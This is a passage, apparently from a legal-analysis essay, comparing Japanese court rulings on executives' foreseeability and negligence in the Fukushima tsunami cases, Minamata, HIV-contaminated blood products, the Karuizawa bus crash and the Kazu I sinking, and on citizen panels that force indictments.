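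A prosecutor would also have had to decide whom to charge, because Kusano mostly described the duty to report as TEPCO's. Muto, who heard the figure first and decided what to do about it, would have been the obvious defendant. A charge against Katsumata would have been weak, because there was no evidence he knew of the calculation.

The Supreme Court could not convict anyone on this basis, because a Japanese criminal court tries the particular act that the prosecution charges. The attorneys had accused the defendants of running the plant without protective measures, and had not mentioned a failure to report. If the judges had convicted them of that failure, the defendants would have had no chance to call evidence about what NISA would have done with the figure. Kusano thought the attorneys could have changed the charge, since the failure to report belonged to the same underlying events and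 they had already amended the charge once for other reasons. But he found nothing unlawful in the lower courts' decision not to order or suggest such a change. Maeda concludes that the opinion makes no difference to the criminal case, which is over, and that nobody can predict its effect on the civil suits for damages.

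## The same tsunami warning in the civil courts

Under Japan's nuclear compensation law, a reactor's operator pays for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault, so evacuees could get money from TEPCO without proving that anyone foresaw the tsunami. The Long-Term Evaluation and the 2008 tsunami calculation did matter when TEPCO's shareholders sued its directors, and when evacuees sued the state for not making TEPCO protect the plant.

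For a while the civil and criminal courts seemed to disagree. Shareholders won their civil case in the summer of 2022, but the Tokyo High Court upheld the criminal acquittals in January 2023. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* described the criminal ruling as at odds with the civil one. A higher court has since overturned the shareholders' victory.

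### The 13-trillion-yen award

The shareholders filed their suit in March 2012, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, an article by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. They sued on TEPCO's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. They claimed 22 trillion yen from five directors for breaching their duty of care to it.

In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found the Evaluation credible enough to require action. It held that all five directors could have recognised the danger and should have ordered tsunami defences promptly. It ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen: Katsumata, Takekuro, Muto and Masataka Shimizu, another former president. About 7.08 trillion was for compensation to victims, 4.62 trillion for decontamination and waste storage, and 1.62 trillion for decommissioning and contaminated water. The fifth did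 not have to pay because his failure began only around July 2010, and the court was not satisfied that an order from him would have prevented the accident in time.

The court thought it was feasible to make the main buildings and the rooms with vital equipment watertight as a precaution. The shareholders said this would have taken about two years without a sea wall. On that view, the warning only had to be good enough to justify installing watertight doors and seals.

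### How the High Court got from doors to a shutdown

The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award on 6 June 2025. *東日本大震災から15年* (2026), a review of the year's developments for the disaster's fifteenth anniversary, reports no later ruling in the suit.

The High Court's judgment, which the Courts of Japan published, first sides with the shareholders on foreseeability. It was enough that the directors could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the 10-metre ground, even if they could not have foreseen one as large as the 2011 tsunami. The buildings on that ground had no defences, and about a metre of water could have cut off all power.

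The judges then asked how definite the danger had to be. They reasoned that if the directors could foresee such a tsunami well enough to be obliged to act, it might come at any time, including before the works were finished. Running the plant until then would mean accepting a disaster, so the directors' duty would have been to shut it down. The warning therefore had to be reliable enough to justify a shutdown, and the directors had to be able to defend that decision to people who cared more about its effect on households and businesses than about the risk of an accident. Justice Kusano had applied a similar test in the criminal case.

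Unlike the criminal courts, the judges gave figures for the cost of a shutdown. The tsunami calculation also predicted flooding at the main site of Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's neighbouring plant, so TEPCO would have had to close both plants. Together they generated about 23% of the electricity used in TEPCO's area. Nuclear fuel cost 0.4 to 0.6 yen per kilowatt-hour, while fuel for thermal plants cost 6.9 to 11.2 yen. Replacing the two plants' output of roughly 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year would therefore have cost some 400 to 700 billion yen a year in fuel alone. Paying that to avoid a loss of 13.3 trillion yen would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of disaster was above about 3 to 5%. Even if the loss were ten times as large, the chance would have to be above 0.3%, and the headquarters' estimate for an earthquake on one stretch of the trench was about 0.19%.

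So the court had good reason to say that the warning did not justify a shutdown. It is less clear why a shutdown had to be the only measure it considered. Someone who learns that her house stands on a flood plain may sensibly order a flood barrier and keep living there while she waits for it. The High Court ruled out this middle course by treating any danger that justified action as one that required immediate action.

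Japan Atomic Power took something like the middle course at Tokai No. 2. It was already planning an embankment that would keep out a tsunami like that of 1677, but not one reaching the 12.24 metres it had calculated from the Evaluation. Between December 2008 and September 2009 it also fitted waterproof doors, shutters and low barriers to the buildings. Some people at the company had asked whether TEPCO's postponement was acceptable. The High Court answered that Japan Atomic Power's reason for the work was not that it foresaw a disaster, and that the doors were inadequate as waterproofing. But the first point helps the shareholders, because it means a company could think the warning justified fitting some doors without thinking a disaster was imminent.

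The judges' better objection to the watertight buildings was that, before 2011, operators tried first to keep water off the site and used waterproofing only as a supplement. The court did not believe that anyone facing a calculated tsunami three to five metres above the ground would have relied on watertight doors alone.

The court also found new reasons to doubt the Evaluation. In the committee's discussions, officials had said it would be better to place the 1611 earthquake off Sanriku "as a warning". The chairman worried that the warning would lose its force if the committee counted fewer earthquakes, because the probability would then be lower. The court concluded that the committee had not reached its view on purely scientific grounds. This weakens the 20% figure, which would fall to about 14% with two earthquakes instead of three, but it has much less bearing on whether such an earthquake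 could happen off Fukushima. The judgment lists six seismologists' answers to the 2004 survey, and none gave that possibility a weight below 0.3.

### Why the state did not have to pay

In their case against the state, the evacuees argued that the economy minister should have used his power under the Electricity Business Act to order TEPCO to protect the plant. A high court agreed that he should have done so by the end of 2006. On 17 June 2022, a month before the shareholders' award, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to one.

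The majority concluded that an order would probably not have prevented the accident, without deciding whether the tsunami was foreseeable. Plants at the time relied on keeping the site dry, so TEPCO would most likely have built a sea wall to the height in the 2008 calculation. The majority thought, as the Tokyo High Court later did in the criminal case, that such a wall would mainly have protected the wrong side of the site. The actual water around the main buildings was also up to 5.5 metres deep, compared with at most 2.6 metres in the calculation. The majority thought the reactors would probably have lost power even with the wall.

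In this argument, the majority called the calculation reasonable because it allowed for the worst case then imaginable. Seven months later, in the criminal case, the Tokyo High Court criticised the same calculation for the earthquake it was based on. The two statements are compatible, since the Supreme Court was assuming for the sake of argument that the minister had accepted the Evaluation. But CNIC goes too far in presenting the 2025 rulings as simply in line with the Supreme Court's, because the Supreme Court majority found a fault in the proposed remedy and did not decide whether the warning was reliable.

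Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, who agreed with the majority, thought the state should bear the greatest responsibility for compensating victims because nuclear power was national policy, but he considered this separate from liability for fault. He compared the case to a railway accident that a safety device would have prevented, at a time when no law required the device and other railways had not fitted it. The reasoning in the JR West acquittals was similar.

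Kusano also wrote a separate opinion in 2022, in which he considered a way to hold the state liable. If an earthquake only as large as the Evaluation predicted would have caused a similar accident, it might be fair to make the state pay for the damage it could have foreseen. He examined each reactor and found that the plant might well have survived such an earthquake. The smaller earthquake would probably not have cut the outside power supply, and most of the equipment that received that power might have stayed dry. But reactor 3 was drawing its power through reactor 2 that day only because of construction work, and reactor 4's fuel happened to be in its storage pool. Kusano was appalled that safety could depend on such coincidences of timing, and said this was a strong reason to think the state had a duty to act.

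### Justice Miura's dissent

Justice Mamoru Miura reasoned that the safety laws were meant to prevent even extremely rare disasters, so officials applying them could not wait for an established view and had to resolve uncertainty in favor of safety. He thought the Evaluation was a reasonable basis for action because leading specialists had examined the competing theories before adopting it. In his view, the minister could have seen by July 2003, more than seven and a half years before the disaster, that an order was necessary.

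Miura drew almost the opposite conclusions from the evidence that the High Court later used in the directors' favor. The headquarters had given the Evaluation a C for its area and probability, but Miura took this to mean only that records were scarce. He thought the disaster council had left out earthquakes off Fukushima because it was deciding which areas should have to prepare plans, a question that had little to do with the science. The High Court said in 2025 that the council's decision counted against the Evaluation, whatever the reason for it.

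Miura also disagreed about which protective works were needed. The calculation showed waves of around 10 metres near the eastern front of the site, so he thought a careful designer would have put a wall there too. Because walls would take years to build, TEPCO would have had to waterproof the emergency power equipment in the meantime and consider measures including a temporary shutdown. The majority relied on the industry's practice of building sea walls, but Miura saw no sign that any plant had been licensed on the basis of one. Operators had instead built plants on ground they considered high enough.

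He had physical evidence that waterproofing could work. The 2011 tsunami did not significantly damage the outer walls and columns of the main buildings, and even the weak doors held back some of the water. This only partly answers the criminal court's doubt about whether doors would have held, because it does not show what pressure TEPCO would have designed them to withstand.

The majority asked what TEPCO would probably have built, given the habits of the time, while Miura asked what it would have had to build to comply with the law. He complained that the majority let the state benefit from years of poor safety thinking. This is fair, but evacuees who claim that an order would have saved them must still show that TEPCO would have obeyed it well enough.

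The ruling has nonetheless been decisive for the state. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held that the state was not liable whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable from the Evaluation, according to a justice ministry summary. On 22 January 2026 the Supreme Court let stand eight high court judgments that had ordered TEPCO to pay but cleared the state, according to a list from the education and science ministry (MEXT), though *東日本大震災から15年* counts nine suits. The figures in MEXT's *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026) add up to about 1,900 people. Other suits continue, and on 16 October 2026 the Sendai High Court ordered TEPCO to pay in another one, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

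### When a late order works better than an early one

Kusano joined the majority in 2022, but in 2025 he suggested that prompt reporting of the calculation might have led to an order that prevented the deaths. The two positions differ mostly in their assumptions about timing. The 2022 majority assumed that TEPCO would have finished its walls before the tsunami, so the reactors would have been running behind defences in the wrong place. In 2025 Kusano assumed an order after April 2008, so the walls would have been unfinished and the reactors idle when the tsunami came.

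This means that a prompt order from the regulator would not have prevented the accident, but a later one might have. If a wall took about four years to build, an order at the end of 2006 would have produced one around the end of 2010. If the order had come a few months later, the reactors might still have been shut down on 11 March 2011.

The comparison shows a gap in the 2022 ruling. The evacuees complained that the minister kept failing to act, but the majority did not consider what an order in 2008 or 2009 would have done. Kanno mentioned that a temporary shutdown might be considered while the walls were being built, but he did not develop the idea.

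### Proof, duty or precaution

| Ruling | Whose duty | Main precaution considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court majority, June 2022 | The state's, to regulate TEPCO | Sea wall | State not liable |
| Justice Miura, June 2022 | The state's, to regulate TEPCO | Sea walls and waterproofing | State liable (dissent) |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Directors', to TEPCO | Waterproofing | Four directors liable |
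| Tokyo High Court, January 2023 | Executives', under criminal law | Shutdown | Acquittals upheld |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Directors', to TEPCO | Shutdown, with works meanwhile | Directors not liable |

The difference in the standard of proof explains little of the difference between the criminal acquittals and the 2022 award. In the shareholders' suit, the district court asked whether there was a "high degree of probability" that an order would have prevented the accident, which is a demanding standard but a lower one than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The High Court heard the same civil suit and reached the same result as the criminal courts. It agreed with them about much of what happened, including that the meeting of February 2008 had not adopted the Evaluation. The main dispute was over whether the known facts were enough to create a duty, and a lower standard of proof does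 not settle that.

The burden of proof matters more to whether the accident could have been avoided. In the evacuees' suit, the high court had presumed that a state order for protective works would have prevented the accident, because the state had not shown otherwise. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption, so uncertainty about whether the works would have been enough counted against the evacuees.

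The content of the duty explains somewhat more. The minister could order TEPCO to meet the safety standard without specifying any works, so Miura could consider several tsunami defences together, which a criminal court cannot do because it is tied to the charge. But the duty does not explain why the two courts that heard the shareholders' suit reached opposite results, since the directors owed TEPCO the same duty in both.

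The courts disagreed about the warning mostly because they considered different precautions. The district court considered waterproofing and found the warning strong enough to justify it, while the judges who considered a shutdown, in the criminal case and later in the civil one, found the warning too weak. However, the choice of precaution was partly the judges' own. In the criminal case, gaps in the prosecution's proof had left a shutdown as the only precaution to consider. In the shareholders' suit, the plaintiffs argued for works that would take two years, but the High Court considered a shutdown instead because it thought a foreseeable danger could not wait. If it had accepted that a warning can justify some protection before it justifies closure, it would have had to decide whether the waterproofing would have worked.

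The High Court said that, after the disaster, courts should move towards accepting a less specific danger as foreseeable for directors of nuclear companies than its own standard required, and so hold them to a heavier responsibility. It did not explain how this fits its view that foreseeability must be strong enough to justify a shutdown. If a vaguer warning is now enough, either directors must close plants on weaker grounds, or a foreseeable danger can sometimes require only measures short of closure.

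## Executives convicted although knowledge was incomplete

Japanese courts have convicted executives who lacked important facts about the danger they were creating. A chemical company's president did not know which poison was in his factory's waste water, and drug company executives did not know how many infected patients would fall ill. The JR West and TEPCO defendants also lacked facts, so incomplete knowledge alone cannot explain their acquittals. It seems to matter more whether the missing fact would have changed what a careful person did.

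### An unidentified poison at Minamata

Chisso's factory at Minamata, in southern Japan, had made the industrial chemical acetaldehyde since 1932. The process also produced methylmercury, which left the factory in the wastewater and built up in fish and shellfish. People who ate enough of this seafood became numb, trembled and lost control of their movements, and some died. According to the Fukuoka High Court, which heard the executives' first appeal, 88 people fell ill around Minamata Bay between 1953 and 1958.

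In August 1958 the factory manager approved works costing 550,000 yen to move the outlet. From early September the waste went to a storage pool, then flowed or seeped into the sea at the mouth of the Minamata River. The court found no earlier case of the disease from eating fish caught north of the river mouth. In 1959, 12 of the 18 new patients lived north of the river mouth.

The criminal charges concerned the new outlet. The Kumamoto District Court convicted Chisso's former president and former factory manager in 1979, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions on 29 February 1988. The Supreme Court dealt with time limits and whether a child harmed before birth can be a victim of this offence, so the reasoning on foreseeability comes from the High Court.

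By mid-July 1958 both men knew that health officials had linked the patients' illness to the factory's waste. On 24 June a health ministry official had told a parliamentary committee that the patients had eaten fish contaminated by some metal, and that the factory's waste was the source. On 7 July the ministry wrote much the same to the prefecture and other authorities, though it called the link a presumption. The manager read the committee's minutes and received the letter, and the president read about the official's statement and the letter in the newspapers. Other suspected sources included a municipal slaughterhouse and dumped wartime ammunition, but none fitted the facts.

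Neither man knew which substance was responsible. Their lawyers argued that they could not be guilty unless they could have foreseen that the waste contained a particular chemical that attacks the brain. The Fukuoka High Court agreed that a vague fear was not enough, and so did not adopt the apprehension theory. But it held that the men needed only to foresee that people might get Minamata disease from fish poisoned by something in the waste, because that was reason enough to keep the waste in the factory. Knowing which compound was responsible would not have changed what they had to do, since every suspected compound left through the same outlet.

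The court was more generous to the prosecution about one of the two victims whose deaths led to the convictions, a child born in August 1960 who had absorbed the poison in the womb and died at 12. Doctors did not report the disease in unborn children until 1963, but the judges thought anyone could have guessed that if a pregnant woman ate the fish, her child might be harmed too. That is plausible, but it is easier to think so after doctors have described the condition.

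Minoru Nomura and Toshimasa Nakazora explain in *Developments in 1988* that, on the prosecution's case, the two men should have stopped the discharge until somebody had established that it was safe. This was a drastic precaution, not far from telling TEPCO to close a plant until its defences were ready. The High Court did not estimate the cost, which could have been very large if the factory had been unable to make acetaldehyde without discharging the waste. The factory may have been able to avoid such a cost, because at the end of October 1959 it began sending the waste back for reuse, although some continued to seep out of the pool.

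Minamata therefore counts against the idea that courts convict only when the precaution is cheap. By 1958 dozens of people were already ill, so nobody needed a forecast to know that the harm could happen. Before the Fukushima accident, specialists still disagreed about whether such an earthquake was possible.

The president was convicted although he had not approved the new outlet. Chisso's written rules let the manager decide and required the company to send the president a copy afterwards, which he received in September 1958. The Fukuoka High Court held that he had the power to stop the discharge and should have used it. It compared such a decision to pressing a button that starts a machine, since the waste then flows without anyone on the spot making another decision. The judges contrasted this with ordinary accidents, where the person directly handling the operation makes the mistake.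 The Amagasaki crash was closer to an ordinary accident in that respect, and none of JR West's presidents received a paper about the danger of the curve.

### Two patients and the arrival of heat treatment

People with haemophilia bleed uncontrollably because their blood lacks a clotting factor, usually Factor VIII or Factor IX. In the early 1980s Japanese hospitals treated them with concentrates of the missing factor, many made from American plasma, some of which carried HIV. Heating the concentrate inactivates the virus. By May 1996, unheated concentrates had infected 1,868 people in Japan, 438 of whom had died, according to figures cited by the Osaka High Court.

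The prosecutions that followed were Japan's first attempt to hold health ministry staff and the heads of a drug company criminally responsible for a mass drug injury, as Niwa noted in *日本における薬害エイズ*, written before the verdicts. The defendants included Dr Takeshi Abe, a former vice-president of Teikyo University; Akihito Matsumura, who headed the ministry division responsible for blood products from July 1984 to June 1986; and executives of the manufacturer Green Cross. The charges concerned only two patients. The first received unheated Factor VIII in early summer 1985. The second had liver disease, not haemophilia, and received unheated Factor IX after an operation in April 1986.

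| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April 1985 | The World Health Organization recommends heat-treated or similarly treated products |
| 12 May to 7 June 1985 | First patient receives unheated Factor VIII |
| 30 May 1985 | A ministry council recognises three haemophilia patients as having AIDS |
| 8 June 1985 | A Japanese medical journal carries a report on the recommendation |
| July 1985 | The ministry approves heated Factor VIII from five companies |
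| 17 December 1985 | The ministry approves Green Cross's heated Factor IX |
| 19 and 26 December 1985 | Ministry advisers call for an end to the use of unheated products |
| 10 January 1986 | Green Cross starts selling heated Factor IX |
| 1 to 3 April 1986 | Second patient receives Green Cross's unheated Factor IX |

No court convicted anyone over the first patient. The Tokyo District Court acquitted Abe on 28 March 2001. On 28 September that year, it acquitted Matsumura over the same patient but convicted him over the second. The Supreme Court of Japan upheld that conviction on 3 March 2008. The journalist Yoshiko Sakurai reported in a 2004 column that the appeal against Abe's acquittal ended without a verdict because he was no longer mentally competent.

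Green Cross's president and vice-president were also convicted over the second patient. On appeal they disputed only their sentences. The Osaka High Court reduced the president's from two years to 18 months and the vice-president's from 18 months to 14 months, but did not suspend either sentence.

### Why the date mattered

There had been warnings by the time the first patient was treated. According to Justice Niro Shimada's dissent in a civil case before the Supreme Court, American health authorities reported in July 1982 that haemophilia patients had died, and suggested that blood products might be spreading the cause. In March 1985, newspapers reported that two haemophilia patients at Teikyo University's hospital carried the virus.

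But specialists did not yet agree on how likely infected patients were to develop AIDS. About 30% of Japan's haemophilia patients had antibodies to the virus, but very few had developed AIDS, and some researchers thought as late as 1986 or 1987 that most never would. Doctors also had no approved heated Factor VIII to switch to, and withholding treatment risked fatal bleeding. The Osaka High Court distinguished the case against Green Cross from the Abe and ministry rulings because those rulings concerned treatment before heated products went on sale.

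This explains the acquittals fairly well but leaves open why Japan had no heated product by then. An American company had received approval for one in March 1983 and announced in May that it would recall its unheated products. The officials and manufacturers would find that question harder to answer than a doctor would.

The medical evidence grew stronger over the next few months, but supply changed more. The Supreme Court of Japan found that once heated Factor IX was on sale, it and other products thought to be safe could meet national demand. Patients with liver disease could also have other treatments for bleeding. The second patient had two more operations without the unheated product.

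Green Cross claimed it had to sell both products because the heated one was scarce. It had planned for sales of 2,000 bottles a month, but its unheated product had sold only about 1,450 in a good month, and 3,326 heated bottles arrived by the end of January. On 12 January the head of sales wrote that it looked possible to stop selling the unheated product. By March the company had too much of the heated product, and it imported no more until June. The main loss from the precaution would have been Green Cross's large unheated stock, on which it made a better margin.

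The executives' conduct also made it hard for them to say that nobody had warned them. From June 1985 Green Cross falsely told customers that its unheated Factor IX contained only Japanese plasma. It repeated this claim in company orders in January 1986, one issued the day before the heated product went on sale. The claim helped the sales staff only because customers thought imported plasma was dangerous. The president knew the claim was untrue, but said that withdrawing it would damage the company's reputation.

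### A low risk for one patient and a near certainty for many

The executives still did not know how deadly the product was. The vice-president testified that he had expected no more than about 0.6% of cases to develop into AIDS. But in August 1985, an internal Green Cross meeting had received an estimate that 20 to 71 of 1,015 infected patients in Japan would develop AIDS. The Osaka High Court thought that by the turn of the year he could have foreseen a rate of around 10%, or about 30% including related illnesses, but even these figures were far too low.

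The judges said that a low rate was no excuse, because offering it as one amounted to telling the dead that they had been unlucky. They also said that nothing outweighs human life, and that a company must act even before scientists can explain how a disease develops. If courts had applied those words literally to nuclear plants, the TEPCO defendants would have had much more trouble defending themselves. But Green Cross could protect its customers by selling them a different product.

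The Supreme Court of Japan, by contrast, called infection and AIDS among patients "an almost inevitable result" of continued use, although it accepted that doctors could not explain everything about the disease. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile given how many people received the product. If 50 patients each have a 10% chance of falling fatally ill, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99%, so a person responsible for all 50 can be almost sure of a death without knowing which patient will die.

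The same could be said of a railway with 2,000 tight curves. But Green Cross could withdraw every unheated bottle without knowing which ones carried the virus, whereas the charge against JR West's executives required them to identify one particular curve.

### An official and a manufacturer who blamed each other

Matsumura argued that the companies that sold a drug and the doctors who prescribed it were primarily responsible for it, and that his division lacked the necessary legal powers. The Supreme Court accepted the first point and said that an official's failure to act does not normally make him criminally liable. It convicted him because the danger was grave, doctors and patients could not tell a contaminated bottle from a safe one, the state had approved the product, and companies were likely to keep selling it if the ministry gave no clear direction. On the second point, the court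 said he should have asked other divisions to use their powers if he needed them.

Green Cross's executives argued, conversely, that the ministry had never told them to stop. The Osaka High Court agreed that the ministry probably should have, but said the manufacturer had the first and final responsibility for its product.

So a regulator's silence did not help Green Cross, although it helped the TEPCO defendants a great deal. The difference is defensible on the facts. The ministry hurried the heated products through approval because of AIDS, and Green Cross cited AIDS in its own application, so the company could hardly take the ministry's silence as a sign that the old product was safe. TEPCO could at least point to the low rating NISA had given the Long-Term Evaluation. Still, the Green Cross judgment shows that Japanese courts need not give much weight to a regulator's inaction when the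 company has better information of its own.

### A ski bus and a tour boat

Two rulings from 2026 concern more familiar dangers. In the early hours of 15 January 2016, a bus taking students to a ski resort left the road on a curve at Karuizawa and fell down a slope. Fifteen people died, including both drivers, and 26 others were injured. On 22 May 2026 the Tokyo High Court upheld the convictions of the bus company's president, Misaku Takahashi, and the employee who had managed its operations, Tsuyoshi Arai (Jiji Press, *Bus Operators Found Guilty Again over 2016 Crash in Karuizawa*, 2026). Takahashi's sentence is three years and Arai's is four.

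The defence said the two could not have predicted the crash. But the Nagano District Court had found in June 2023 that they could have predicted that the driver might cause a fatal accident, and that they let him drive without properly understanding how well he could. The court blamed them for not knowing how he would perform on that road. The precaution was to check how well he drove before giving him the job, which would have cost very little compared with running the tour.

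In both the Karuizawa and Amagasaki crashes, a driver lost control of a passenger vehicle on a curve. But at Karuizawa the doubt was about one particular driver rather than drivers in general, and the company had an obvious way to resolve it. The case therefore gives some support to Maeda's suggestion that failing to study a danger can itself be negligent, at least where checking is a normal part of the job.

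The second ruling concerns the *Kazu I*, a tour boat that sank off the Shiretoko peninsula in Hokkaido on 23 April 2022. Of the 26 people aboard, 20 died and six are still missing. On 17 June 2026 the Kushiro District Court sentenced the operating company's president, Seiichi Katsurada, to five years in prison, the maximum, and his lawyers appealed the same day, according to Jiji Press. The judge said that Katsurada could easily have foreseen the accident.

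A hatch on the boat did not close properly and let in water as the boat rolled. Katsurada was guilty whether or not he knew about the hatch, because the court treated the decision to sail in dangerous weather as the direct cause. The forecast for that afternoon was clearly beyond the limits in the operating standards, and other operators had told the captain to call off his afternoon trip. Katsurada was also the company's operations manager, so he had a duty to know the forecast and order the captain not to sail.

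He testified that he had agreed with the captain on a shorter route than usual, but the court did not believe him. It noted that he could easily have given the order. The precaution would have cost the company a day's fares.

The hatch plays much the same role in this ruling as the carbonised path does in the Ikoma tunnel decision. It helps to explain how the accident happened, but a person could see the need for the precaution without knowing about the hatch. The comparison would be less convincing if the hatch had caused the boat to sink in calm water, because prosecutors would then have had to show that Katsurada had some reason to inspect the hatch.

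### What separates the convictions from the acquittals

| Case | Earlier victims of the same danger | Warning about this particular danger | Precaution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minamata | 88 local patients | The ministry named the factory | Stop the discharge, possibly at great cost | Convictions |
| First blood patient, 1985 | Patients in Japan and abroad | International advice to use treated products | Withhold treatment with no approved heated substitute | Acquittals |
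| Second blood patient, 1986 | More patients in Japan and abroad | Official advice and the company's own documents | Switch to a safer product | Convictions |
| Karuizawa | Not an issue | Unchecked skill of one driver | Check the driver first | Convictions |
| Shiretoko | Not an issue | Forecast beyond operating limits | Cancel a trip | Conviction, under appeal |
| JR West | Derailments in different conditions | None about this curve | Fit cheap equipment at one curve | Acquittals |
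| TEPCO | None at the plant | Disputed tsunami calculation | Shut down the plant | Acquittals |

Earlier victims help the prosecution because they prove that the danger is real. But there were earlier victims in 1985 too, and the courts acquitted both defendants over the first patient. The Shiretoko court found the danger of a storm at sea obvious without needing an earlier sinking as proof. A cheap precaution also helps the prosecution, but JR West's executives were acquitted even though ATS was cheap, and Chisso's were convicted even though it may not have been cheap to stop discharging waste.

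A breach of a safety rule can be strong evidence, since whoever wrote the rule has identified the danger and chosen the response. Katsurada could not easily call the weather unforeseeable when the operating standards barred him from letting the boat sail in it. JR West had no equivalent rule requiring ATS at the curve. In the Minamata case, though, the High Court did not need a broken rule, because it relied on what the ministry had told Chisso.

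All the convictions involve a recognised type of danger, such as poisoned fish, infected blood or rough seas. A conviction requires such a danger, but this requirement is too broad to decide a case, because trains overturning on curves are also a recognised danger and the JR West executives were acquitted.

A better way to sort the cases is to ask whether the missing fact would have changed what a careful person did. Chisso's managers should have stopped the discharge whichever compound was poisonous, Green Cross should have recalled its product whichever bottles were infected, and Katsurada should have kept the boat in harbour whether or not the hatch closed. At TEPCO, the case for a shutdown depended on the missing fact, which was whether a large tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima. JR West's executives needed to know which curve was dangerous in order to put ATS there, and they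 did not know.

No Japanese court has stated this as a rule, although the High Court's reasoning about Minamata comes close. The rule also does not explain the case of the first blood patient, where the lack of a safe substitute mattered at least as much as missing knowledge. The result also depends on the charge. If prosecutors had accused JR West's managers of never looking for dangerous curves, ignorance of one curve would have been a much weaker defence.

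### Whether small companies are easier targets

The two newest convictions suggest a less flattering explanation, that courts convict the heads of small companies and acquit the heads of large ones. The president of a small tour operator may deal with the boat, the captain and the weather himself, while a railway president has layers of staff below him and can truthfully say that the information never reached him.

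The older cases show that working in a large organization does not fully protect individuals from conviction. Chisso had a head office, a board and formal rules about which decisions went to the president. Green Cross had an American subsidiary and an executive committee, and Matsumura worked for the state. The courts convicted the two company presidents because they had the important information and the power to act on it, and Green Cross's president had approved the sales orders himself.

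The sentences do not show clear favouritism either. Katsurada received five years and Takahashi three, compared with 18 months for Green Cross's president, but the Green Cross charge covered one death, while Katsurada's covered 26 people and Takahashi's 15 deaths. At Karuizawa, the employee who managed operations received a longer sentence than the president.

Size probably does matter indirectly. In a large organisation, knowledge can be spread so thinly that no single person knows enough to be guilty, and establishing what happened can take far longer. Prosecutors did not indict the Chisso executives until 4 May 1976, nearly 18 years after the outlet moved, and the trial court ruled that the prosecutors were too late for five of the seven victims. The Supreme Court excused the delay because the pollution was unprecedented and its cause was exceptionally hard to establish.

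A handful of cases cannot settle the question, particularly because prosecutors choose which ones to bring and normally have little reason to charge an executive they expect to be acquitted. But public prosecutors had declined to charge six of the seven JR West and TEPCO defendants, so most of the large-company acquittals come from cases they did not choose to bring.

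## Forced indictment by citizen panels

Japanese prosecutors normally make the final decision on whether someone stands trial. However, a Prosecution Review Commission, a panel of 11 citizens, can review and override a decision not to charge. Panels in Kobe and Tokyo sent six of the seven JR West and TEPCO defendants to trial.

The commissions date from 1948. The Allied occupation authorities wanted Japan to elect its prosecutors or let citizens decide on indictments through an American-style grand jury. Japanese officials resisted both ideas, and the commissions were a compromise, according to Mari Hirayama's *検察審査会の強制起訴制度* (2020). For sixty years a panel could only advise, and if prosecutors again refused to indict, the case was over. An amendment in force since 21 May 2009 makes a panel's second vote for indictment binding. According to Kitagawa's *Railway Accidents and the power of prosecution*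 (2014), the amendment was meant to make prosecutions reflect public opinion.

### From a refusal to a trial

A lottery among voters selects the members, who serve for six months. Victims, bereaved relatives and people who filed a criminal complaint can apply for a review, and a panel can also start one itself. The case then goes through up to four stages:

1. **First vote.** Eight of the 11 members must agree in order to find that indictment is appropriate. Six are enough to find that the prosecutors' refusal was unjust, or that it was right.
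2. **Reconsideration.** The prosecutors must look again at any refusal the panel has criticised. If they still refuse, or do not answer within three months, the case returns to the commission, but only if eight members had voted for indictment.
3. **Second vote.** The panel must now take advice from a lawyer and hear the prosecutors' view. Indictment again needs eight votes.
4. **Trial.** A court appoints attorneys, who file the indictment and conduct the prosecution.

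Suspects have no guaranteed hearing before trial. Hirayama cites scholar Hideaki Kawasaki's criticism that a suspect who has persuaded prosecutors to drop a case can have that decision overturned in a procedure he takes no part in. Legal advice to the panel is also optional at the first vote, and in 2018 panels took it for only 43 of 2,329 suspects.

### The votes on JR West and TEPCO

In the JR West case the process took about five months. On 22 October 2009 the Kobe panel voted for charges against Ide, Nanya and Kakiuchi. The prosecutors again refused to charge them on 4 December, and the panel held its second vote on 26 March 2010, according to Maeda. The crash happened four years before the reform, but the new rule covered any case in which the first vote came after the reform took effect.

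In June 2012 the Fukushima complainants accused TEPCO and 33 people, including 15 government officials. After prosecutors declined to charge anyone in September 2013, the complainants asked a citizen panel to review that decision for only six TEPCO officers. They explained in a later application, *審査申立書* (2015), that they had little material showing what each person had done and wanted to keep the issues clear for the panel.

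On 23 July 2014 the Tokyo panel found that indictment was appropriate for Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto. For a fourth man, the former managing director Akio Komori, it found only that the prosecutors' refusal to indict was unjust, so his case ended when they refused again on 22 January 2015. The second vote to indict the other three came on 17 July 2015, and the appointed attorneys indicted them in February 2016.

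The complainants also sought charges against two TEPCO engineers and three officials of the regulator, NISA. Prosecutors declined in April 2015, and the executives' trial remained the only criminal trial to arise from the accident, as AFP reported in *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025). TEPCO's tsunami engineers had brought the 15.7-metre figure to Muto. Prosecuting engineers could easily punish the staff who warn their superiors, and so discourage future warnings.

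### What the Tokyo panel expected of nuclear executives

The complainants' lawyers quoted the panel's reasons at length in a petition for the second vote, *東京電力役員の強制起訴を求める上申書* (2015). The panel held that directors of a nuclear operator owe an extremely high duty of care, because an accident does enormous and very long-lasting damage. It cited the Supreme Court's statement, in a ruling on the Ikata nuclear plant, that safety reviews exist to prevent even the remotest chance of a disaster. The panel reasoned that because nobody can predict exactly when, where and on what scale a natural disaster will strike, executives should take any well-founded prediction seriously and consider measures on the assumption that unexpected things happen.

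In August 2005 an earthquake shook the Onagawa plant harder than its design assumed, and in July 2007 the same thing happened at TEPCO's own Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. Two such earthquakes in two years suggest that the industry's estimates of natural hazards were too low, and a careful executive might have wondered about the tsunami estimates too. But they do not show that the sea would reach the buildings at Fukushima Daiichi, and the courts wanted grounds specific to that danger.

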